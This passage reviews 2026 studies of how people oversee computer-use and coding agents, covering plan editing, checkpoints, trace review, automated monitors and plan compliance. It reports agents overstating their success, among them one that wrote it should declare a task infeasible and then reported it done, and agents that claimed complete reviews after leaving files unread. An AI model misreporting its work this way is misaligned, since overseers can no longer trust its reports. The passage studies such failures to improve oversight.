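| 3. Television repair | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| 4. Alarms | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| 5. Flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| 6. Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

Trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the share of correct results ranged from 0% to 98%. The group that could correct only actions saw the same plans. With its answers included, trust averaged 87% for both the flawed and the perfect plans, so these readers as a group did not tell good plans from bad ones.

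This trust was not equally misplaced in every task, and the scoring obscures the differences. The researchers asked participants whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome, but scored the answers against their own rating of the plan. In task 2, they counted everyone who trusted the plan as wrong, although 78% of the runs in this group turned out fine. (The 78% is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which says that the agent could not complete this task correctly without the full card number, something the plan never told it to look up.) In task 6, they counted the same answer as right, although nearly every run failed. Trust was most clearly misplaced in task 1, where the plan was flawed and no unedited run succeeded, yet 89% of this group trusted the plan.

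He and colleagues suggest that the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)", and added that a couple clearly needed another look. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment didn't compare tidy plans with messy ones.

Being able to edit a plan didn't make people's trust in it more accurate. Average calibrated trust in the plan was 0.50 in both editing groups, and 0.51 and 0.50 in the other two. People who reported more experience with automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the execution had gone right (a correlation of −0.20), as were people who tend to trust technology in general (−0.17).

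### Effort, averages and an old model

People who could edit plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration on a standard workload questionnaire. They were less confident in the plans, and people who could correct actions were less confident in the execution. He et al. treat the lower confidence as a cost. It might have been useful if it had made people more suspicious of the flawed plans, but their yes-or-no answers hardly changed.

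The average share of correct results did not differ significantly between the groups. People who could only edit the plan got 47% of tasks right, compared with 54% for people who could change nothing. These averages depend heavily on the choice of tasks, and editing would look better with more plans like the one in task 1 and worse with more like the one in task 4. Editing significantly lowered the average rating of the plans, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. The true drop may be a little larger, because the researchers excluded four people who had produced low-quality plans on more than three tasks.

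The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, so its error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents. A current agent would probably notice two transactions in one step and carry out both. It might also notice when an edit had removed a detail that was still in the user's request. The findings about people should last longer, because people haven't changed as models have. If better models write good plans more often, there will be fewer bad plans for careful editing to fix and more good ones that careless editing could spoil. A reader who has approved fifty good plans in a row may also not read the next one very closely, but this experiment had only six short tasks and couldn't test that.

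### Avoiding a problem and stopping one

In a more recent experiment on live websites, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four ways for people to supervise agents that operate ordinary software, with 48 participants. They describe each strategy by how the person delegates work to the agent and how closely the person stays involved while it acts. They also separate how often the agent takes a problematic action from how often the person manages to intervene once such an action is visible, which a single success rate would combine.

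The plan-based strategies had lower rates of problematic actions, but they did not improve people's success at intervening as much. Across all four strategies, the choice more reliably affected how many problems people faced than how well they dealt with them.

A small invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that an agent takes a problematic action in 40 of 100 tasks, and that the person stops half of them. Then 20 get through. If agreeing on a plan first reduces the number of problematic actions to 20, and the person still stops half, only 10 get through. In general:

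harmful actions = problematic actions × (1 − share stopped)

Approving the plan has halved the harm here without making the person any better at supervising, and it might make her worse. If she relaxes after approving the plan and stops only a fifth of the remaining problems, 16 get through, only slightly fewer than 20. Someone who has approved a plan therefore has fewer problems to look for, but there is no good reason to expect her to spot the ones that remain.

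Interviews and other qualitative evidence in the same study suggest that whether people intervened depended partly on the controls they had and partly on whether they could recognise when a risky moment needed their judgment. Task 6 of the earlier experiment fits this explanation. Participants who could correct actions had the controls they needed to replace route 1 with route 2, but a proposal to select route 1 looks like a routine step unless the person compares the itinerary with the original request.

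The two experiments measured different outcomes, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Editing plans gave no overall benefit in one, while plan-based supervision was associated with fewer problematic actions in the other. An agent can avoid every problematic action and still fail to finish the task, and a person can make a plan less effective without making it dangerous. A live website also gives an agent more opportunities to do something unwanted than a simulation with a short list of permitted actions. The result on problematic actions needs repeating, because 48 people is a small sample for comparing four strategies.

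Chen, Zhang and colleagues found no strategy that people preferred on every subjective measure. The clearest differences were in trust, and these depended on context.

### Reasons for planning together

Mozannar and colleagues are more hopeful about planning with Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype in which users edit and accept a plan. They call this co-planning and give four ways it could help. The plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood an ambiguous request. The user can add what she knows about how to do the task, such as which site sells the right charger. She may be better at planning than the agent in some fields. And because she knows what the agent intends to do, she may not need to watch it so closely.

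The paper presents these as hypotheses, and the experiment with 248 people bears on two of them. Its participants were not reliably better planners than GPT-3.5, at least in the agent's own format. The last hypothesis also looks risky if approving a bad plan leads people to watch the agent less. The first two hold up better because they require only that the person know what she wants or some fact that the agent lacks, not that she be a good planner. The experiment could hardly test them, because it gave every participant the same written request with a fixed correct answer.

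Mozannar and colleagues ran Magentic-UI on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, to measure whether help from a user improves results. A language model played the user. It commented on the plan, answered when the agent asked for help, and gave its own answer if the agent failed to produce one. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Simulated user | Questions answered correctly | Tasks in which the agent asked for help |
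|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
| A stronger model (o4-mini) | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| The same model, with extra information about the task | 51.9% | 10% |

These gains are large for so few interruptions, but it's impossible to tell how much of them came from the plan. The simulated user with extra information, which included a solution plan written by a person, supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks. That could account for much of the increase of almost 22 percentage points. The researchers tuned the prompt to keep the simulated user from giving away the answer, but it still did so in 6% of the tasks where the agent gave a final answer.

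Mozannar and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since real people can step in whenever they like. That seems too optimistic, because real people can also trust a flawed plan or delete a step the agent needs, whereas the simulated user had a correct plan to work from. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites Magentic-UI, Cocoa (a planning tool for researchers) and the browser assistant CowPilot as showing that agents do better with a person involved, but Magentic-UI's measured improvement came from a language model acting as the person.

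The prototype's designers also watched 12 real users, who each spent an hour with it and ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices for an aquarium. Seven of them edited plans before the agent started, usually to add personal preferences. Planning together should support this kind of edit best, because even a skilled agent can't guess what somebody likes on a pizza. Participants generally found it easy to say what they wanted in a plan, and several thought the agent followed it faithfully. However, three were disappointed that it ignored their changes, and five found the plans wordy or the steps overloaded.

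Plans also left out things that nobody had thought of in advance. One participant found that the agent had assumed she did not live in Washington State when it looked up the aquarium's prices. Ten of the 12 participants tried to change part of the plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. Four wanted to go back to a finished step, change it and rerun the task from there.

One participant in this study reported being "generally quite lenient on the plans" for lack of a clear picture of how the system worked. Another noticed that the agent was taking an aquarium's prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust the result anyway. A clearer display would not have helped in that case, because the participant had already seen the problem. The study was too small and informal to show how common such trust is, and Mozannar and colleagues did not measure whether the system saved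 anyone time.

### Editing the plan while the agent works

People in both of these studies ran into the limits of a plan that they had settled at the start. Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, describe an agent for ordinary desktop and web software whose plan stays open to revision during the run. The plan at any moment has two parts:

P = (C, U)

A revision to the plan may change any of the remaining steps but must leave the completed ones unchanged. This stops the planner from rewriting the whole task when the user wants to correct one detail, and it keeps an accurate record of what the agent has done. Revising the plan does not undo completed steps, so if one of them entered a wrong number, a new step later in the plan has to correct it.

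In PLOVER, the user can edit the remaining steps, type an instruction or draw on a screenshot, for example to circle the right menu. The planner then proposes a revision, shows it beside the current plan and waits for approval. PLOVER also checks for signs that the agent is stuck. If the agent keeps repeating the same actions and the screen barely changes, PLOVER stops the current step, marks it as failed and proposes a way to recover.

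Six people tried an early version in sessions of 30 to 60 minutes. They had trouble working out what a proposed plan would do, and most couldn't easily tell whether the agent was making progress. All six found drawing on a screenshot more precise than words for pointing to a place on the screen, but several weren't sure how their drawings would change the plan.

Venkatesan and colleagues then tested whether an expert's help could improve failed runs. They chose 38 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed in OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of computer tasks. PLOVER, working alone, failed or only partly completed 26 of them. An expert then supervised new runs of those 26 tasks and intervened about twice in each. Of these runs, 17 succeeded fully, 6 improved to a partial success and 3 still failed. Typing an instruction took less than 15 seconds, editing the plan less than 20 and drawing on a screenshot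 less than 30. These times exclude the minutes the expert spent watching.

The expert was the paper's first author, who knew the system far better than an ordinary user would, so the paper treats the result as an upper bound. The result shows that a correction in the right place can make many failed runs succeed, but it doesn't show that most people would know where to make one.

Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to the corrections. PLOVER completed 12 of the original 38 tasks without help, although an earlier agent had failed all of them. That agent was a different system, but success on such tasks probably also varies from run to run. The researchers did not rerun the 26 failed tasks without help to see how many would succeed on a second attempt. They also did not have the expert correct an agent whose plan was hidden, so the test can't separate the benefit of a visible plan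 from the benefit of an expert telling the agent which menu to use.

Many of the corrections depended on what was on the screen. The paper gives the example of an instruction to use the supplier menu on the left, not the archived list. A person approving a plan beforehand would have no reason to mention the archived list unless she already knew that the two menus looked alike.

### Experts, long tasks and finished results

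None of these experiments shows how well experts review plans for their own work. The 248 Prolific participants had no special knowledge of currency trading or television repair, and the one expert in the PLOVER test was an expert on PLOVER. Our researcher with the learning-rate schedule knows her training code and has views on what makes a comparison fair. She might spot an untuned baseline far more often than a member of the public spots two transactions in one step, but she would be reading a longer and more technical plan.

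The tasks were also short. He and colleagues expected people to finish all six in about 30 minutes, with 10 more for those who could change both plans and actions. Magentic-UI's successful runs on a benchmark of web tasks took a median of just under two minutes, and its median plan had two steps on three of four benchmarks. Mozannar and colleagues warn that editing may become too burdensome as plans grow. With runs this short, the experiments barely test whether approving plans prevents long reruns.

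The most important gap is that no group in the 248-person experiment could review a finished result, reject it and order a rerun. The checkpoint experiment doesn't fill this gap because it didn't compare its checks with approving a plan.

The currency task allows a rough comparison, which He and colleagues don't make, between people's trust in a plan and their trust in its execution. Each participant reported both. In the group that could change nothing, every plan was flawed and every run failed. Only 11% distrusted the plan, but 48% distrusted the execution. In the group that could correct only actions, 20% distrusted the plan and 44% distrusted the execution. The participants were thus two to four times as likely to distrust the failed run as the plan that caused it.

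This is a single task, and it was easy to judge afterwards because the user had asked for two transactions and the agent had made only one. An untuned baseline would not leave such a gap in the results.

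## Experiments on checking results and work in progress

People who look only at a finished run can often tell that something went wrong but not where. Zhou and colleagues saw this before they built their model of checkpoints, when they watched eight people supervise the agents Manus, ChatGPT Agent and Browser Use. Each person did five tasks, including booking a trip, turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet and cooking onion soup in the video game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the end of the other four.

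In 5 of the 40 trials, the participant failed to identify an error. Two of these were hotel bookings in which people could disagree about what was wrong, since the agent sometimes picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. The other three were in Overcooked. Participants could see that the outcome was wrong, but they overlooked the agent's first mistake because the agent had carried on and they expected it to correct the mistake later.

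The agent's description of a step often didn't match what it had done. In one travel booking, the list of actions showed a click on 4 July as the start date, while the screenshot showed 9 July, so someone who read only the list would have had no reason to object. Seven of the eight participants were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. One of the agents let them take control at any time, but six said they were still unsure when to look.

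### Checkpoints compared with a final check

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people do shopping, image-editing and Overcooked tasks. Each person did each task twice, once with the agent stopping at the model's checkpoints and once checking only at the end. The two versions had different content but an error at the same stage of the run. As in the model, the agent then had to redo the first wrong step and everything after it.

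The mean time to finish a task fell from 264.7 seconds with a final check to 228.9 seconds with checkpoints, a saving of 13.5%. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The Overcooked task had 16 steps, and the agent took about 10 seconds on each. If step 2 is wrong and the person checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 15 steps, which takes 150 seconds. If the person instead checks after step 4, the agent redoes three steps in 30 seconds. But if step 15 is wrong, the agent redoes two steps either way, and the earlier checks took time without finding anything. Waiting for the agent took 78% of the experiment's time, so the number of repeated steps mattered more than how quickly people found the error. Each check was also 38% shorter with checkpoints, because people had to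 think only about the latest steps.

The agents in this experiment were simulated. Participants saw prepared screens, with a fixed time per step and an error that the researchers had placed in advance. The model placed its checkpoints using assumed success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step. At those rates, about a third of runs would contain no error, and checkpoints would only add time to them. Every pair of runs used to calculate the 13.5% contained an error. However, a steady error rate also makes the first error more likely to come early, when checkpoints save the most time. The average saving in ordinary use could therefore be quite different.

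Newer agents also make fewer mistakes. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop agent that fully solved 290 of 361 benchmark tasks, with about 19 actions per task. If every action were equally likely to fail, independently of the others, this result would imply a success rate of almost 99% per action. At a 99% success rate, Zhou and colleagues' simulation placed a single check at the end. Checkpoints may therefore save little time with an agent this reliable on tasks this short.

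The 48-person experiment measured how long people took but did not measure how many errors they missed. In a survey afterwards, 39 participants preferred the checkpoints and 81% agreed that checkpoints reduced errors, but these answers are impressions.

### Reading the trace of a finished run

After an agent finishes a run, a person can look for mistakes in its trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, reports three studies of how well this works with Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

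In the first study, people supervised the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks described earlier, apparently in the same sessions. Among finished attempts, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium comparisons were wrong. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In the incorrect pizza order, the agent added two items to the cart, but the participant read the log, which showed three, and believed it.

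Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried condensing it into three formats. These were a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short written justification with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether finished answers were right, and could still open the full trace. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written justification and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took them longest, at almost nine minutes per answer compared with six and a half. Each format came with its own tasks, so some of the difference may be due to how hard the tasks were.

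People who approved a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Participants who trusted flawed plans in the experiment by He and colleagues made a similar mistake. A sensible sequence of steps is poor evidence that the agent carried out each one properly.

For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the trace. Each requirement was marked with a tick, a question mark or a cross, and clicking it led to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web freely.

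Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new interface, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published percentages and averages also imply how the judgments divided. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Answer and verdict | Ordinary trace | Mean confidence | New interface | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and rejected | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Wrong, but approved | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
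| Right, and approved | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Right, but rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | |

People caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with or without the new interface, but catching one took 230 seconds with it and 271 without. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface, only because nobody using it rejected a right answer.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were much surer of the right answers they approved than of the wrong ones, so doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. Each average for wrong answers is based on only 11 approvals, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The interface's design is a plausible cause. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick.

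A catch rate of 13 in 24, or 54%, is well below the 80% in the invented example with imperfect reviewers. At 54%, undetected failures in that example would rise from 7.2% to 16.5% with result review alone. Reading the plan as well would reduce them to 12.1%, so reading the plan would help more than it did at the 80% catch rate. This assumes that the reader catches 60% of bad plans, and the currency task gives little reason to expect that.

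### Taking part while the agent works

If people struggle to reconstruct a run afterwards, they might do better to follow it as it happens. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) makes this case with Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel. Before it starts, Pista shows its planned actions and a list of decisions the user can edit, such as how to treat missing values. It then stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. The user sees the formula and the reason for it, and can ask a question or correct that step alone. If later steps depend on the correction, Pista redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

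The researchers tried a simpler version of Pista with 8 people and then ran a comparison study with 16. Each participant in the second study did two short financial tasks, one with Pista and one with the same agent without these features. The agent without them changed the spreadsheet directly and then summarised what it had done.

Sabouri and colleagues' measurements give little support to their conclusion that participants caught errors that a later review would have missed. Participants met 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% without it. They identified an average of 2.12 problems per session with Pista and 1.75 without it, but the paper does not mark this difference as statistically significant, and the count includes problems that Pista pointed out.

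The conclusion rests mostly on what participants said. One said the walkthrough brought up a formatting decision they would not have thought to check. That is believable, but people can't easily know what they would have found in a review they never did. A stronger test would put the same errors into both versions of the task and count how many of them participants found. Several of the participants' examples concern the list of decisions that Pista shows before it starts, so they support reviewing a plan at least as much as supervision during the run.

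Participants seemed to understand the work better with Pista. When the researchers asked them to explain what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.38 relevant points after using Pista and 2.94 after using the ordinary agent. That understanding matters to someone who has to defend the spreadsheet later, even if its numbers are no better. Participants' corrections were also about half as long with Pista, because they could refer to one step without restating the whole task.

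Participants also trusted Pista more, although its results were about as good as the ordinary agent's. One said that because of this trust they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". As with the ticks in the Magentic-UI interface, a clearer view of the agent's work may have raised people's trust faster than it improved their checking.

### What a report of success is worth

Many people will skip the trace and read only the agent's closing report. In Kumar and colleagues' test, 71 of the 361 runs failed. The agent reported success at the end of 64 of these, ran out of steps in six, and hit a content filter in one. It could explicitly declare failure but never did in about 9,100 calls to the model. The agent mentioned any obstacle in only 3 of the 64 false reports.

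This made the agent's report nearly useless as evidence that a task was done, at least to someone who already knew the agent's overall success rate. Of the 331 runs that ended with a claim of success, 267 (80.7%) had succeeded, compared with 80.3% of all runs.

Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate deception, and the agent was often more candid in its trace than in its report. In one failed run, the agent wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible", and then reported the task as done, so a person who read only the last message would have missed the admission.

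Coding agents also misreport their work in everyday use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They also studied a separate set of claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69% overstated success. Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 more turns from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

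In one of these sessions, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The code discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment. The changes in the diff matched the report. The user discovered the failure by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that contradicted the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reader can usually believe an agent that admits its work is unfinished, and should ask for evidence from one that claims to be finished.

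A report can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap, so a reader would not know which file to open. Runs with such claims were also more likely to miss defects the researchers had planted.

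### Adding the trace to the diff

A reviewer who reads the diff doesn't have to rely on the agent's claims about the code, but the diff doesn't show what the agent tried, assumed or tested. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured whether the agent's trace helps reviewers find more problems. The reviewers were all language models.

The researchers had three coding agents each carry out 113 programming tasks, which gave 339 implementations. To list the problems in each implementation, they had a model compare it with a reference solution that the reviewers never saw. The model wrote 882 review comments in total. The researchers also tested this method on 100 code changes that people had already reviewed, and it recovered about 81% of the human comments.

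The main measure was recall:

Recall = reference comments that the reviewer also raised / all reference comments

The table gives the average over six combinations of coding agent and review tool. The last column covers the 51 comments that explained why an implementation failed its task.

| What the reviewing model had, besides the code | All comments | Comments explaining a failure |
|---|---|---|
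| Diff only | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| Diff and full trace | 25.9% | Not reported |
| Diff and the messages in the trace, without tool calls or output | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| Full trace, from which it first picked useful evidence | 27.8% | 31.7% |
| Full trace, which it first organised into questions linked to evidence | 30.4% | 40.4% |
| Full trace, which it consulted after reviewing the code | 27.1% | 32.5% |

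Simply supplying the full trace helped in only four of the six combinations. The reviewing models opened about 10% of its text. They did best when they first turned the trace into a list of questions, each with a place in the code to look and a check to run. This method was also the most expensive. It typically cost $1.13 to $2.06 per review, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for the diff alone. Reading only the messages was nearly as effective overall and cost $0.45 to $0.60.

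In one example, the diff contained a fault, and the reviewing model got the idea for the test that exposed it from the agent's message. The agent was adding a feature to a Python library that converts data into typed objects. It wrote that its new code would still use the custom conversion functions that developers had registered. To test this claim, the reviewing model registered such a function, ran the new code and found that the code ignored it.

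The comparison has an important flaw for anyone deciding whether to read traces, because the models given only the diff did not get the task description, whereas the trace and everything derived from it included the user's request. Some of the improvement may come from knowing the request, which a person who delegated the task already knows. Luo and colleagues also did not measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, so a method with higher recall might waste more of a developer's time.

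Even the best method missed about 70% of the reference comments. Some of these comments may not describe real defects, because an implementation can differ from the reference solution and still be valid. In every combination, the models that saw only the diff also found problems that the question-based reviewers missed, so the trace can supplement reading the code but can't replace it.

Unlike the reviewing models, the 12 people who used the improved Magentic-UI interface did not find more errors with a well-organised trace. This may be because the interface showed them evidence for the agent's claims, while the models turned claims into questions and ran code to answer them. This explanation is untested, and the studies differ in many other ways. If the explanation is right, a person reviewing an agent's work should use the trace to decide what to test.

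### Bad plans carried out correctly

A trace can also reveal trouble while the agent is still working. Kumar and colleagues built a monitor that watches for warning signs, including phrases like "going in circles", unusually long output and screens the agent has already visited. At one setting, it flagged 42.3% of failed runs, typically 31 steps before the end, and 6.6% of successful ones. Over all 361 runs, those rates would give about 49 flagged runs, 30 of them failures. A person who examined only those runs would have much less to read but would miss 41 failures.

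The monitor works best when the agent struggles for a long time. It caught none of the failures in the document and media-player tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and report success. Checking the final screen may not help much either. A language model that judged runs from a single screenshot did no better than chance, though a person who knew the task might notice more.

A monitor that looks for signs of struggle can miss errors in the plan itself. In one document-editing task, the agent correctly carried out a plan that contained wrong assumptions about the document's styles, and the result would have scored 0.29 out of 1. Given the right content, the same agent scored 0.99. Nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs. The untuned baseline in the learning-rate experiment is a mistake of this kind, so such a monitor would probably miss it.

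Kumar and colleagues also came close to comparing better planning with supervision during the run, though models played both roles. They reran 70 of the failed tasks in two ways. In one, a stronger model wrote the plans and the original agent carried them out. In the other, the original agent made its own plans, and the stronger model stepped in only when the alarm went off, to correct the agent or make it plan again.

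Better planning and supervision each rescued 23 tasks, and 17 of these were the same. The stronger model wrote a plan for all 70 tasks when it was planning, but intervened in only 38 runs when it was supervising. But a second attempt can succeed by luck, and Kumar and colleagues note that chance could account for 13 of the changed results under each approach. The six tasks that only better planning rescued and the six that only supervision rescued are therefore weak evidence that the two approaches fix different failures.

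## Measurements and incidents of agents departing from plans

Even a sound plan can fail, because the agent may not follow it. Coding agents often get a standard plan written into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness places before the user's request. Nothing forces the model to follow that plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely models follow such plans in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent.

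The agent's task was to fix reported bugs in real software projects. Its default plan had four phases:

1. Navigation: find and read the relevant code.
2. Reproduction: write and run a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code to fix the bug.
4. Validation: run the test again, and write further tests of the fix.

The agent ran on four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small model specialised in code. The bugs came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. The researchers compared eight plan settings: the default plan, no plan, a plan without reproduction, a plan without validation, one that added the project's existing tests at the start and end, one that added a closing summary, one that put the patch before reproduction, and the default plan with a reminder every five steps.

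### How the compliance score works

A program labels each of the agent's actions with a phase. Running the project's existing tests counts as a foreign phase, because the default plan mentions only new tests. Plan compliance then combines three scores:

Coverage = plan phases that appear in the run / all plan phases

Order = most plan phases whose first appearances are in the planned order / all plan phases

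Fidelity = all plan phases / (all plan phases + foreign phases in the run)

Plan compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

The last line is a geometric mean, so a very low score on one part pulls down the overall score even when the other two are high.

In one of the paper's examples, a run covers all four phases but starts with the second. Reproduction first appears at step 1, navigation at step 5, patch at step 8 and validation at step 10. Listed in the planned order, those positions are 5, 1, 8, 10. The longest rising sequence in that list has three members (1, 8, 10), so the order score is 3/4. Coverage is 1, and if the run has no foreign phases, fidelity is also 1 and plan compliance is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

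The same formulas give these scores for other simple runs:

| Run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Plan compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four phases in order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four in order, plus the existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Reproduction before navigation | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| No reproduction | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Navigation and patch only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

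A skipped phase lowers the score more than a misplaced one because it reduces both coverage and order. The score doesn't measure how well the agent carried out each phase. The run that scores about 0.91 failed to fix its bug. In the learning-rate experiment, an agent that trained each schedule with one seed instead of three would still get a perfect 1 by this measure, because it would have trained, tuned and compared in the right order.

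### What the agents did with the plan

The models differed a good deal. The next table shows their average scores on SWE-bench Verified in the setting with reminders. The scores for the three parts are from runs that fixed the bug.

| Model | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance, bug fixed | Compliance, bug not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
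| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Devstral-small went through the phases in order and added some of its own. The DeepSeek models rarely added phases, but they skipped some or did them in the wrong order. Every model except Devstral-small tended to skip the reproduction test. GPT-5 mini skipped it mostly on easier bugs, where the bug report often contained enough to find the fault, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones.

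That habit complicates the link between compliance and success. Under the default plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly more in runs that fixed the bug. DeepSeek-V3 showed no clear difference. GPT-5 mini complied slightly more in its failed runs, probably because those bugs were harder, though this difference was not significant either.

Removing the plan is a better test of whether it helps, and all four models fixed fewer bugs without it. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini because they went through most of the same phases anyway. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, which mostly read some code, patched it and stopped when they had no plan. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop even though it had followed the plan least, so a plan can help an agent that follows it only loosely.

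Liu and colleagues report that an incomplete plan did more harm than no plan. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction step. They seem to have treated the missing step as one to skip. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it submitted wrong patches that it would otherwise have tested and improved.

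The rule has exceptions. DeepSeek-V3's performance fell only slightly when the plan omitted validation, a step it tended to skip anyway. DeepSeek-R1's collapse without the reproduction phase is hard to interpret because the model produced malformed tool requests in 349 tasks, which is more a failure to operate the harness than to follow a plan. Nobody has tested whether the rule holds for plans that people approve, but if it does, reviewers should look for missing steps at least as carefully as for wrong ones.

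Adding sensible steps to the plan didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs when the plan began with running the existing tests, and Liu and colleagues think the long test output distracted it from the bug. Adding a summary step at the end made little difference to any model except DeepSeek-R1, which again produced malformed requests.

All four models fixed more bugs when given the reminders every five steps, but compliance improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. The reminders may therefore help in a way the phases don't capture, such as by bringing the agent back from a search through unrelated folders.

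On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models in particular alternated between reading and patching without reaching validation. The 13% figure is rough because it covers only 31 of the 266 Python tasks. The models fixed almost none of the tasks, so the researchers kept only those that at least one model had fixed with the default plan.

Results also varied from run to run, so the researchers ran the default plan three times. The main findings held when they repeated their analysis on the tasks that had the same outcome each time, between 287 and 401 per model.

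### Causes the study tested and causes it proposed

The experiments varied the text of the plan, so they show what happens when a plan is absent, incomplete, reordered or repeated. They provide less evidence about why agents depart from plans. Liu and colleagues offer several explanations, some better supported than others.

Habits from training are the best-supported explanation for these departures. Each model followed a routine when it ran without a plan, and many departures matched that routine. DeepSeek-V3 tended to skip reproducing the bug with or without a plan. Devstral-small wrote the reproduction test before the patch even when the plan put it after. But the researchers didn't train any models, so they can't show that training produced these routines.

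They also propose that the model attends less to the plan as file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning pile up after it in the context. The benefit of reminders fits this idea but doesn't establish it, especially since most models' compliance barely changed. A direct test would fill the context with irrelevant text without changing the task.

Models may also have seen the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or successful solutions to them, during training. Lower compliance on SWE-bench Pro would fit this, because its designers tried to keep its tasks out of training data, but those tasks are also harder, which could also explain the difference. Liu and colleagues speculate that DeepSeek-R1 made malformed requests because its training rewarded short-term success too strongly.

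### Useful and harmful departures

GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran the project's existing tests, a step that isn't in the default plan. This lowers the fidelity score but is good practice, because a patch can fix one bug and break something else. In a harmful departure in the same study, an agent read the code, patched it and submitted the patch without running any tests, and the patch didn't work.

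Following the plan can also do harm. In some tasks, the model wrote an incorrect reproduction test, then repeatedly changed its patch to satisfy it. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. Each model had between 4 and 16 tasks that it could solve reliably only without the plan, although it may have remembered the fixes from its training data.

A compliance score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so Liu and colleagues recommend using it as a warning sign, not a target to maximise. They also read Devstral-small's refusal to postpone the reproduction test as a preference for the more effective workflow. It could equally be habit, since the model did the same thing everywhere, and an agent that departs from a plan out of habit will also do so when the plan's order had a good reason.

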